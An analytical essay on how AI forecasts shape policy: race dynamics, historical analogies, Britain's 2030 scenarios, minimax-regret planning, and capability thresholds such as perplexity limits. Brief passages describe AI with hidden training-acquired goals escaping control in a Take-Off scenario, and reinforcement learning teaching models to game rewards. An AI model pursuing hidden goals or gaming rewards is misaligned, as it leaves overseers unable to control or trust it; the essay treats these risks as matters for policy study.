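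## Whether forecasts change the events they describe

Publishing a forecast of superhuman AI can make the forecast more or less likely to come true, because it reaches the engineers who might build such AI and the governments that might stop them. Planners therefore have to ask both whether a forecast is right and what people will do if they believe it.

### How a belief can start a race

Suppose two countries, A and B, are developing AI, and each can either be careful or rush. Being careful takes longer but avoids accidents. The table gives A's payoffs in made-up units, and B's are the same with the roles reversed. The first number in each cell is the payoff A expects if it sees no great advantage in being first. The second is the payoff A expects if it believes that a country that rushes while its rival is careful will gain a decisive lead, which adds 5 units to the winner's payoff and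 subtracts 5 from the loser's.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 10 without the belief, 10 with it | 7 without the belief, 2 with it |
| A rushes | 8 without the belief, 13 with it | 4 without the belief, 4 with it |

Without the belief, A does better by being careful whatever B does (10 against 8 if B is careful, 7 against 4 if B rushes). The belief makes rushing the better choice for A in both cases (13 against 10 if B is careful, 4 against 2 if B rushes). If B believes the same thing, both rush and each gets 4 instead of 10. The technology is the same with or without the belief, so the belief alone makes the two countries race, even if there was never a decisive lead to win.

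With these numbers, rushing is A's better choice whatever B does once A thinks the chance of a decisive lead is above 60 percent. If the lead were worth ten times as much, the threshold would be 6 percent. A forecaster who says superintelligence is unlikely but would let its owner rule the world could therefore do a lot to start a race.

Both countries have to hold the belief, though. If only A holds it, A rushes, but B still prefers a payoff of 7 to one of 4 and stays careful. The danger is that B sees how much A is spending and concludes that the prize must be real.

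In many of the same forecasts, superintelligence could also escape control. Suppose both countries believe this and so value every outcome in which either rushes 20 units lower. A then does better by being careful if B is careful (10 rather than −7), but still does better by rushing if B rushes (−16 rather than −18). Each country would be careful if it were sure the other would be. A frightening forecast can therefore slow a race, but in this example only if the rivals trust each other or can check each other's behavior.

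### Evidence that talk of a race matters

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of talking about an AI race from those of running one and of winning one. They argued that talk alone could make governments less willing to cooperate or to think carefully about safety, and could set off a real race. They wanted leaders to describe AI as a shared project instead. They explained how rhetoric could do harm but didn't measure whether it has.

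In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the competitive pressure to the belief that AGI is coming. They build on Vinge's point about competitive advantage and propose adding a "competition explosion" to the intelligence explosion that Chalmers analysed. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

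That is also an argument rather than a measurement. Companies would compete even if they didn't believe in superintelligence, because selling AI already brings in a lot of money. To show that the belief matters, a researcher would have to find decisions that ordinary competition for customers doesn't explain.

The founding of OpenAI may be an example of a forecast changing the events it describes. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for more than twenty years that superintelligence could kill everyone. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more to speed up AGI than anyone else, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, and nobody can test what would have happened without Yudkowsky. But Altman helped found OpenAI, so his account is better evidence than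 most that a warning about superintelligence helped bring it closer.

Forecasts can also affect the evidence for later forecasts. Fisher and Severini point out that Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, rejected Kurzweil's and Vinge's arguments about dates and relied on surveys of AI experts instead. About 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who created the polls. Fisher and Severini think many experts had probably got their expectations from writers such as Kurzweil. If so, the survey results were partly a repetition of older forecasts, not new evidence. When a survey agrees with a published forecast, planners should check whether the respondents had already read that forecast.

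### The missile gap

The Pentagon, which had neglected long-range rockets in the late 1940s, made the opposite mistake a decade later. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence officials forecast that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the officials had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States was ahead, and historians often put the true number of Soviet launchers at four.

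Kennedy's government knew this within his first year in office, and the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built up its own force and overtook the American one in numbers around 1970.

The original forecast helped to produce an arms race, though it didn't fulfil itself, because the Soviet lead never appeared when the officials expected it. It wasn't the only cause, since the Air Force wanted more missiles and also gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet threat. The later build-up suggests that a false belief may be corrected too late, after contractors have received orders and generals have made plans.

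Satellites could count missile launchers. A photograph of a data centre shows roughly how much power it uses, but not how capable its AI is or whether the company has taken precautions. A false belief about a rival's AI could therefore last longer than the false belief in a missile gap did.

### "Situational Awareness"

In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that China could catch up by stealing American companies' work. He expected the United States government to eventually run a project comparable to the Manhattan Project.

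Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control seriously, and he wanted a comfortable American lead partly so that the United States could use some of it to slow down and make its systems safe. A country with a two-year lead could delay for six months and stay ahead, which a two-month lead wouldn't allow. But the plan works only if the lead survives. A Chinese official convinced by his essay would hold the belief that starts the race in the table, and would have every reason to try to eliminate the lead.

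In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The recommendation closely resembles the essay, but its wording and timing don't show that the commissioners got the idea from him, because people had been comparing AI to the atomic bomb for years.

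American policy was already competitive when Aschenbrenner published. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China twenty months earlier, in October 2022. In the podcast episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, the host introduces Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, as someone who had been at the centre of efforts to stay ahead of China. Aschenbrenner can't have started this rivalry, though he may have persuaded some readers that it was a contest for superintelligence.

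It is also unclear whether China wants the same thing from AI as the United States. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a guest on Interesting Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), finds it hard to call this a race because the two countries have very different goals for AI. If he is right, the United States is closer to the case in which only A holds the belief. The worst American policy would then be one that convinced China to hold it too. That risk is a stronger reason for caution than the complaint that *AI 2040* takes racing for granted, because it applies even if every American official already assumes there is a race.

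### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also fail because people took it seriously. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and would mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been exaggerated.

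Both were probably partly right. The fault was real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that still had it miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But countries that spent much less on repairs, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. That suggests the bigger spenders wasted some of their money, although the countries that spent less benefited from software that suppliers had repaired for everyone.

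If people act on a warning and no disaster follows, it can be hard to tell whether the danger was real. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a danger is real. If it is real, disaster follows 80 percent of the time when nobody acts, but only 10 percent of the time when people act. If nobody acted and no disaster happened, the planner should lower the chance that the danger was real to about 17 percent. If people acted and no disaster happened, the planner should lower it only to about 47 percent, because disaster was unlikely whether or not the danger was real.

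The ozone layer is an easier case. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. Scientists can credit the treaty with some confidence because they measured the gases, understood the chemistry, and could simulate what would have happened without it. In one such simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone disappeared by 2065.

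Nobody could do the same calculation for AI. If the United States and China slowed their research in 2027 and no takeoff happened by 2032, defenders and critics of the slowdown could argue indefinitely about whether it had prevented one.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by stating in advance what their forecasts assume. The AI Futures Project, for example, gave its dates for a superhuman AI researcher on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development much. Forecasters should also state what would count as slowing it, because otherwise they could blame every missed date on a minor law.

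Forecasters can't excuse past misses by saying that their warnings changed events. No government slowed AI research in 2025, so the warning in *AI 2027* doesn't explain why progress fell short of its scenario. Bill Joy doesn't have that excuse either, because nobody gave up nanotechnology in response to his essay.

### Attention to present harms

Critics also fear that a forecast can do damage without anyone acting on it. If ethical concern is as scarce as Nordmann thinks, people who read about human extinction might worry less about biased hiring software or fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

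The experiments had 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. The participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

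Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment they raised it slightly, perhaps because bad news about AI makes people warier of AI in general. In the third experiment, every group, including people who had just read about extinction, rated present harms as more likely than catastrophes.

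One result did support the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. With the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance, chance alone can produce three or four apparent effects. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, and its figures are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points.

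That is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which reading one alarming article makes people stop caring about anything else. But someone filling in a survey can rate every danger 9 out of 10, while a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings must choose how many to spend on extinction and how many on discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, accordingly treats the experiments as leaving open the effect on official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The participants also read a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards, so the experiments are weak evidence about the effect of years of coverage.

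Institutions' actions in 2023 give a mixed answer. In May, hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Biden's executive order on AI in October still addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic dangers. In November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work that included AI's effects on democracy and workers. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit that month, three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects connected with catastrophe, while one covered elections, rights and fairness together. The organisers argued that other bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. This is reasonable for an international summit, but it doesn't show that those bodies had time to deal with them.

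A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee also said that catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out.

None of this shows what officials would have done in 2023 if nobody had mentioned extinction. Researchers could get closer to an answer by counting hearings, staff and grants before and after the statement, and comparing the counts with those for a technology that attracted no such warnings.

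### What officials have read

Critics and defenders of speculative forecasts both tend to assume that the forecasts influence governments. For example, Grba (2025) writes in *Insidious Imaginaries* that speculation about AI often has "wide-reaching practical consequences", but doesn't measure any. The public record contains a few clear cases of such influence and many more coincidences.

The clearest case came less than two weeks after the extinction statement, when António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed steps towards governing AI worldwide. According to Fisher and Severini, he presented them as a response to scientists and experts who had declared AI a threat on a par with nuclear war, and said "We must take those warnings seriously." Because he named the warning as his reason, this is direct evidence that it influenced his proposals, but it doesn't show whether member states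 acted. Fisher and Severini also object that he treated the signatories' view as the experts' shared view, when experts disagreed about whether AI would transform society at all.

*AI 2027* reached a reader in high office, Vice President JD Vance. In a May 2025 interview, he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by an earlier guest. That guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Douthat interviewed in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Axios also reported that Vance had read the scenario.

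thezvi, in *AI #117*, quotes Vance's answers at length, and they show that reading a forecast is different from accepting it. Vance rejected the idea that AI would put huge numbers of people out of work. He pointed out that there are more bank tellers now than when cash machines arrived, and expected truck drivers to work better hours for higher wages. He worried more about teenagers forming attachments to chatbots, and about a world in which nobody's bank account was secure.

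Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. This is the reasoning in the last version of the table, where A wants to be careful but rushes if it expects B to. thezvi took the answer as an encouraging opening bid from someone who might agree to a pause if China did. That seems fair, but Vance made no commitment, and we can't tell from the interview how he would have answered if he hadn't read *AI 2027*.

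Vance has also given reasons for competing with China that don't depend on superintelligence. In an interview reported by The Blaze, he put the American lead in chips, infrastructure and engineers at 12 months to two years, and warned that if China caught up, the United States might never regain its edge. Two months after his conversation with Douthat, the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. Officials had already been worrying about China for years, so it is hard to credit or blame *AI 2027* for that plan.

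### "Super intelligence" in autumn 2026

Two government initiatives have since been given names that include "Super Intelligence", which may give the impression that forecasts of superintelligence are now widely accepted in Washington. In late September 2026 the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with a channel for reporting incidents. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence.

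The names are misleading. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had proposed replacing it with "super intelligence" in government documents. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out before either announcement that the new term already had another meaning. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the task force's name to the rebranding. The task force's job is to coordinate federal policy on all kinds of AI, and its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel director.

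China didn't adopt the term "super intelligence". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to call AI by that name. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one has "AI" where the American one has "Super Intelligence". The agreement therefore looks like a response to forecasts of superintelligence in the American statement, but like ordinary technology diplomacy in the Chinese one.

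The timing also suggests a possible link, since the AI Futures Project called in July for an American-Chinese deal to slow AI down and the two governments announced their dialogue in September. But they agreed to talk and to report incidents, and neither promised to slow AI down. The AI channel was also part of a wider effort to prevent misunderstandings. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications as well.

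Warnings in general may still have had some effect. The announcement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. But Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), while Xi was more measured and said that AI must develop under human control. Memos, drafts or later testimony might show which arguments persuaded the negotiators. Until then, the dialogue is weak evidence for the influence of any particular forecast.

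The choice of words could still matter. Trump wrote that the task force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". An American official may read that as a promise to sell more software than China, but a Chinese planner who takes the term in its older sense could read it as a plan to build a machine that outthinks everyone. The planner could use the new channel to ask which Trump meant.

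## How to plan for extreme futures without betting on one

Governments have to make AI policy while forecasters still disagree about whether a takeoff is coming. Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that people can't agree on the probabilities or even on which outcomes are possible. One way to cope is to describe several very different futures and look for a robust policy, which does acceptably well in many of them even if it isn't the best in any.

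### Five versions of 2030

Britain's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the Government Office for Science published in June 2026 for all departments to use, is built this way. It starts from six "critical uncertainties", questions that matter a great deal to the future of AI and that nobody can yet answer. They are how capable AI becomes, how many companies and countries have access to the best systems, whether AI stays secure and under control, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far nations cooperate. Each of the five scenarios gets a score from 1 to 5 on each question:

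| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, AI share prices fall, and AI causes less disruption than people expected. In Open Frontier, progress slows just as much, but models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best ones, and attackers exploit them faster than defenders can respond. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task from 2029. It has hidden goals it picked up in training, and it already runs critical systems because people caught up in an arms race dismissed the warnings.

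In the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI is equally capable and can do most of what a person working remotely can do. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, companies replace workers, unemployment reaches recession levels and most of the profits go abroad. An employment ministry that asked only how capable AI will be would miss whether companies keep or replace workers, the difference that matters most to its work.

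The method dates from 2023, when the list had five uncertainties. Each had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and threw out combinations that didn't make sense together, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office made job displacement a separate uncertainty, rewrote all the scenarios, and added a new one, Augmented Growth, to balance the risks with more of the opportunities.

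The five scenarios leave out several possibilities. The only one with a takeoff also has the lowest possible scores for security and cooperation, so a reader could easily conclude that a takeoff has to go badly. No scenario shows AI stalling at its 2026 level, because even a capability score of 1 means AI that writes nearly all code and is substantially better than today's. None shows very capable AI spreading slowly because of laws, habits or high prices, although the office acknowledges that this might happen and Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to it.

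Officials are meant to test a policy against all five scenarios and ask where it fails, who gains or loses, and which actions help in more than one. They also ask what they should measure to tell which future they are heading for.

The office deliberately gave no estimate of how likely each scenario is. This keeps officials from planning only for the most likely one, but it also keeps them from telling whether the chance of Take-Off is above the break-even probability for a given precaution. They will end up assuming some probability anyway. Perhaps they will treat all five scenarios as equally likely, which gives Take-Off a 20 percent chance, or ignore Take-Off because it sounds like science fiction.

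Timing raises the same problem. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at RAND, an American research institute, in which players advise a simulated National Security Advisor during an AI crisis. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. British officials who read that Take-Off begins in 2029 still need to decide for themselves whether to prepare for 2029 or 2045.

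### Choosing a policy without odds

RAND researchers had already developed a method for such choices. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes called for what is now known as robust decision-making. Analysts usually estimate the probabilities first and then choose the policy with the best average result. Robust decision-making starts with the policy:

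1. Take a policy that somebody is considering.
2. Use a computer model to run it through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions.
3. Find out what the futures in which it fails have in common.
4. Change the policy to deal with those conditions, and run it again.
5. Ask the people in charge whether the remaining failures are likely enough to worry about.

Planners judge probability only at the last step, when just a few conditions remain. RAND researchers later tried the method on a Southern California water agency's long-term plan. The plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: the region became much drier, climate change reduced the water it could import, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency needed to judge how worrying that combination was and watch for it, but it didn't need a probability for every possible climate.

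Nobody has a model of how AI will change the world that is comparable to a hydrologist's model of a river basin, so running AI policies through thousands of computer-generated futures would give a false impression of precision. Planners can instead compare policies by hand across a few futures. A common rule for this is minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose largest regret in any of those futures is smallest. A policy's regret in a given future is the difference between its result and the best result any available policy would have achieved there.

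Here is an invented example with three policies and three futures. The numbers in brackets are regrets:

| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 10 (0) | 8 (0) | −100 (80) | 80 |
| Strict licensing | −2 (12) | 1 (7) | −20 (0) | 12 |
| Monitoring with a prepared brake | 8 (2) | 7 (1) | −30 (10) | 10 |

Monitoring means that the government measures what AI can do and has the laws and equipment ready to stop development quickly. In each of the three futures, some other policy does better, but not by much, so monitoring is the best choice overall.

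The answer depends on which futures are on the list. Without the takeoff, "no measures" wins because it is the best policy in both remaining futures and so has no regret. Someone who persuades a government to put a takeoff on the list has therefore changed the policy without saying anything about how likely a takeoff is. If slow progress is left out instead, strict licensing wins, because its largest regret falls to 7 while monitoring's stays at 10. Britain's health department left out the two scenarios with slow progress when it adapted the official set, and that kind of omission could tilt an exercise like this one toward strict licensing.

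Minimax regret gives a lot of power to whoever lists the futures to consider. Anyone can invent a future in which a particular policy turns out to be disastrous, and the method gives it the same weight as any other. Planners therefore need a standard for deciding which futures to include. A fair standard might require a mechanism that experts can examine and some sign that it is already at work. A takeoff would meet this standard, since AI already does some AI research, but Hansson's polywater scenario would not.

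Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding a policy the government would reject can change which of the other policies it chooses. Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy, a total halt to AI research, with results of −40, −40 and −5. Its largest regret is 50, so the government wouldn't choose it. But it improves the best possible result in a takeoff from −20 to −5, which raises monitoring's largest regret to 25 and licensing's to only 15, so licensing now beats monitoring. A planner who uses the rule should add and remove a few options to see whether the choice changes.

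Even rough probabilities can make the choice much safer. Suppose slow and continued progress are equally likely if there is no takeoff. Monitoring then has the best average result whenever the chance of a takeoff is between about 2 and 44 percent. A forecaster who says 5 percent and one who says 40 percent can therefore recommend the same policy. The government only has to decide whether the chance is in that range, which is much easier than agreeing on a number.

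### Resilience and nonproliferation

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also look for policies that don't depend on one forecast. They recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and limit the harm, whatever caused it. They think people can't identify AI's risks well enough in advance to rely on preventing them, and that holding companies liable afterwards isn't enough, partly because it can be hard to prove what caused the harm. They divide resilience policies into four kinds:

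- **Protecting society in general.** Governments support a free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy, which help against many shocks besides AI.
- **Building the ability to respond.** This includes research on risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government and international cooperation.
- **Preparing particular defences.** Examples are early warning systems, compulsory reports of accidents, protection for whistleblowers, and help for software developers who use AI to defend against attacks.
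- **Spreading AI and control over it.** Governments encourage competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three kinds "no regret" policies because they help whatever AI turns out to be. That is a little generous, since money a government spends on any of them can't be spent on something else. Early warning systems are cheap, but fairer labour markets are expensive and people disagree about what they would look like. Still, none of these policies looks like a mistake, whether or not superintelligence arrives.

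The main alternative is nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Governments can restrict exports of advanced chips, require a licence to build certain models, or ban open models. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would be hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a model keeps falling. Governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance, and criminals would ignore the licences. They also think nonproliferation encourages people to neglect defences that would work even if somebody stole a model. A terrorist who gets advice from a chatbot still needs dangerous materials and equipment, so restricting those helps regardless of where the advice came from.

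They compare the danger of relying on a few models to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. If only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees can study those models closely for safety problems.

These are good reasons not to rely on nonproliferation alone, but weaker reasons to reject it as a way of gaining time. If export controls delay a rival's hacking model by a year, software companies have an extra year to repair the flaws it would have found. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about falling costs implies that the delay is temporary, but it still helps if defenders use the time to make such repairs.

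The fourth kind of resilience policy conflicts directly with nonproliferation, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede. If AI remains a normal technology, open models let hospitals, small companies and defenders use it without depending on a few suppliers, but if someone develops superintelligence, open models could put it beyond anyone's control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise between resilience and nonproliferation would work. Open models could also cause serious harm without superintelligence. In the British Open Frontier scenario, AI progress has slowed, but criminals and hostile states still use AI to run cyberattacks that last for weeks.

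One proposal is for governments to promote open models cautiously for now and be ready to change course. A government can later change its subsidies or the number of regulators, but nobody can recall a model that a million people have downloaded. Governments would keep more options open if they let companies publish a model only after customers had used a controlled version for a year. People would have time to discover what the model can do, but the benefits of open release would arrive a year late. A year may still be too long for a small company or too short for someone who expects a takeoff, which justifies the doubt that a robust plan always exists.

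### Where the two camps agree

In July 2025, researchers from both sides of the debate spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of the AI Futures Project then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan and Kapoor. The article, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists eleven points of agreement.

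Both camps thought AI would soon match or beat experts on most existing tests, but might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that the normal-technology view would not hold if anyone built and deployed "strong AGI" within a decade. Strong AGI means AI that could do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

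The other points concern what people should do:

- Treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and don't give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is.
- Keep today's AI from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
- Require developers to explain their safety measures, and have independent auditors test their models during and after training.
- Build up enough expertise in government to follow what AI companies are doing.
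- Help useful AI spread through the economy.
- Watch for rapid, secret improvement in AI, which could be catastrophic.

Both camps expected that the world would probably look much as it did in 2025 until early 2029, and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. These developments make the earlier forecasts look dated, but they don't require anyone to withdraw the recommendations, none of which depended on a date.

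The agreement has limits. The AI Futures Project thinks that if researchers don't solve alignment, every other way of controlling strong AGI will eventually fail. Narayanan and Kapoor trust those other methods more. The list also leaves out the most expensive and restrictive measures, including licences, bans on open models and a treaty with China. The five people have shown that governments can do quite a lot without settling what the next twenty years will bring, but they haven't agreed on what to do if auditors find a serious danger.

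RAND made a similar attempt in March 2026 with *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it that leaves people with real control over their lives, and enough stability among rival powers to build it. Each depends on the other, because countries that fear an attack won't take their time over safety, and a country that has lost control of its AI can't keep a promise to its rivals.

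A centre at Fudan University soon published a Chinese translation. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, the centre's Yuan (2026) highlighted the claim that the United States and China both want to avoid futures in which they can no longer decide things for themselves. That is a plausible basis for talks, but it doesn't help a minister choose between banning superintelligence and trying to build it first, because supporters of either policy could agree with it.

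Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, turn the idea into something closer to a strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. They would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare for rivals' military AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The strategy should do well if progress is gradual, but defences against other countries' weapons will not help much if a takeoff ends in the loss of control over American AI.

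Officials in Washington have also shown interest in "no-regrets" measures. In January 2026, two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, met experts to discuss how the government could guard against misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and loss of control, and what warning signs might show that AI was becoming more general and autonomous (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

For some dangers, there is no measure that everyone can support. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, urges governments to prepare for the full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. It warns that countries may decline if they adopt AI too slowly, and that people may lose their place in decisions if countries adopt it too much. Neither faster nor slower adoption protects against both dangers, so a government has to choose a pace and watch for signs that it is wrong.

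### Threshold commitments

A threshold commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a measured capability or danger reaches a stated level. It lets planners consider a wider range of futures now, including extreme ones, and constrain policy only if that level is reached.

Stock exchanges already plan for crashes without having to predict them. After automated trading apparently contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, American regulators introduced new circuit breakers. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent in a day, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, and nobody has to hold a meeting during the crash to decide this. The rule stopped trading four times in March 2020.

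AI companies have written their own versions, called safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the abilities that would make a model intolerably dangerous without enough safeguards. One is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. A company can test for this by having novices attempt a simulation of the key steps, with or without the model, and comparing how many in each group succeed. The framework also explains how the results affect decisions about developing or releasing the model.

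Suppose 10 percent of novices succeed without the model and 30 percent succeed with it. The model has tripled their success rate, but somebody still has to decide whether that increase is intolerable. A company that sets the limit after seeing the results can choose one that lets the release go ahead, so its promise is more credible if it publishes the limit first.

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, went further than most because it committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Dario Amodei had argued a month earlier that if one company held back, others would carry on. That is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but it was just as true in 2023. A government whose plan relied on Anthropic's promise would have lost that protection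 without any say in the decision.

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on AI capability that would apply to everyone. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, says that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

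OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the yardstick a week earlier, when he called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He proposed perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. A perplexity of 8 means a model is as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so better models have lower perplexity. Each company would adopt the same limits and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

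Perplexity has an advantage as a measure over the computing power used in training, which some laws use as a threshold. Companies keep finding ways to build better models with the same computing power, so a limit based on it gets looser every year. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) made this point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures even though they show competitors where the company stands.

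Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. He agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but he objected to using perplexity as the limit. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model tries things and gets rewarded for good results.

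The last objection is the most worrying. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to get rewards in ways its makers didn't intend. A limit that encouraged companies to use more of it might make AI less capable than it would otherwise be, but harder to control.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would slow if perplexity could no longer improve. It compares open models released at different times that had the same perplexity after pretraining. Their scores on a broad index of capability still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. At that rate, two years of progress would take nearly four. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' models. The slowdown might well be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve perplexity would move their researchers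 and computers to other kinds of training.

### When the brake fails

In the invented example, monitoring wins only because its brake limits the damage from a takeoff to −30. But the brake might fail, and the takeoff would then be as bad as with no measures. If we average the takeoff results with and without brake failure, weighted by their probabilities, monitoring still has the lowest maximum regret only if the brake works at least 97 percent of the time. No AI company or government has a brake with a record close to that.

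Minimax regret is very demanding here because it ignores how likely a takeoff is. If a takeoff has a 10 percent chance, and slow progress and continued progress have 45 percent each, monitoring has the best average result as long as the brake works at least about one time in five. So an unreliable brake can be well worth having, but a government that expects a takeoff shouldn't drop stricter measures because it has one.

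A brake can fail if the measurement that triggers it comes too late. The length of the tasks that leading models can finish has been doubling about every three months. If a company tests its models every four months, a model could pass the threshold just after one test and handle tasks two and a half times as long as the threshold by the next. The company can allow for this by setting the threshold well below the dangerous level, but it would need a much larger margin in a takeoff.

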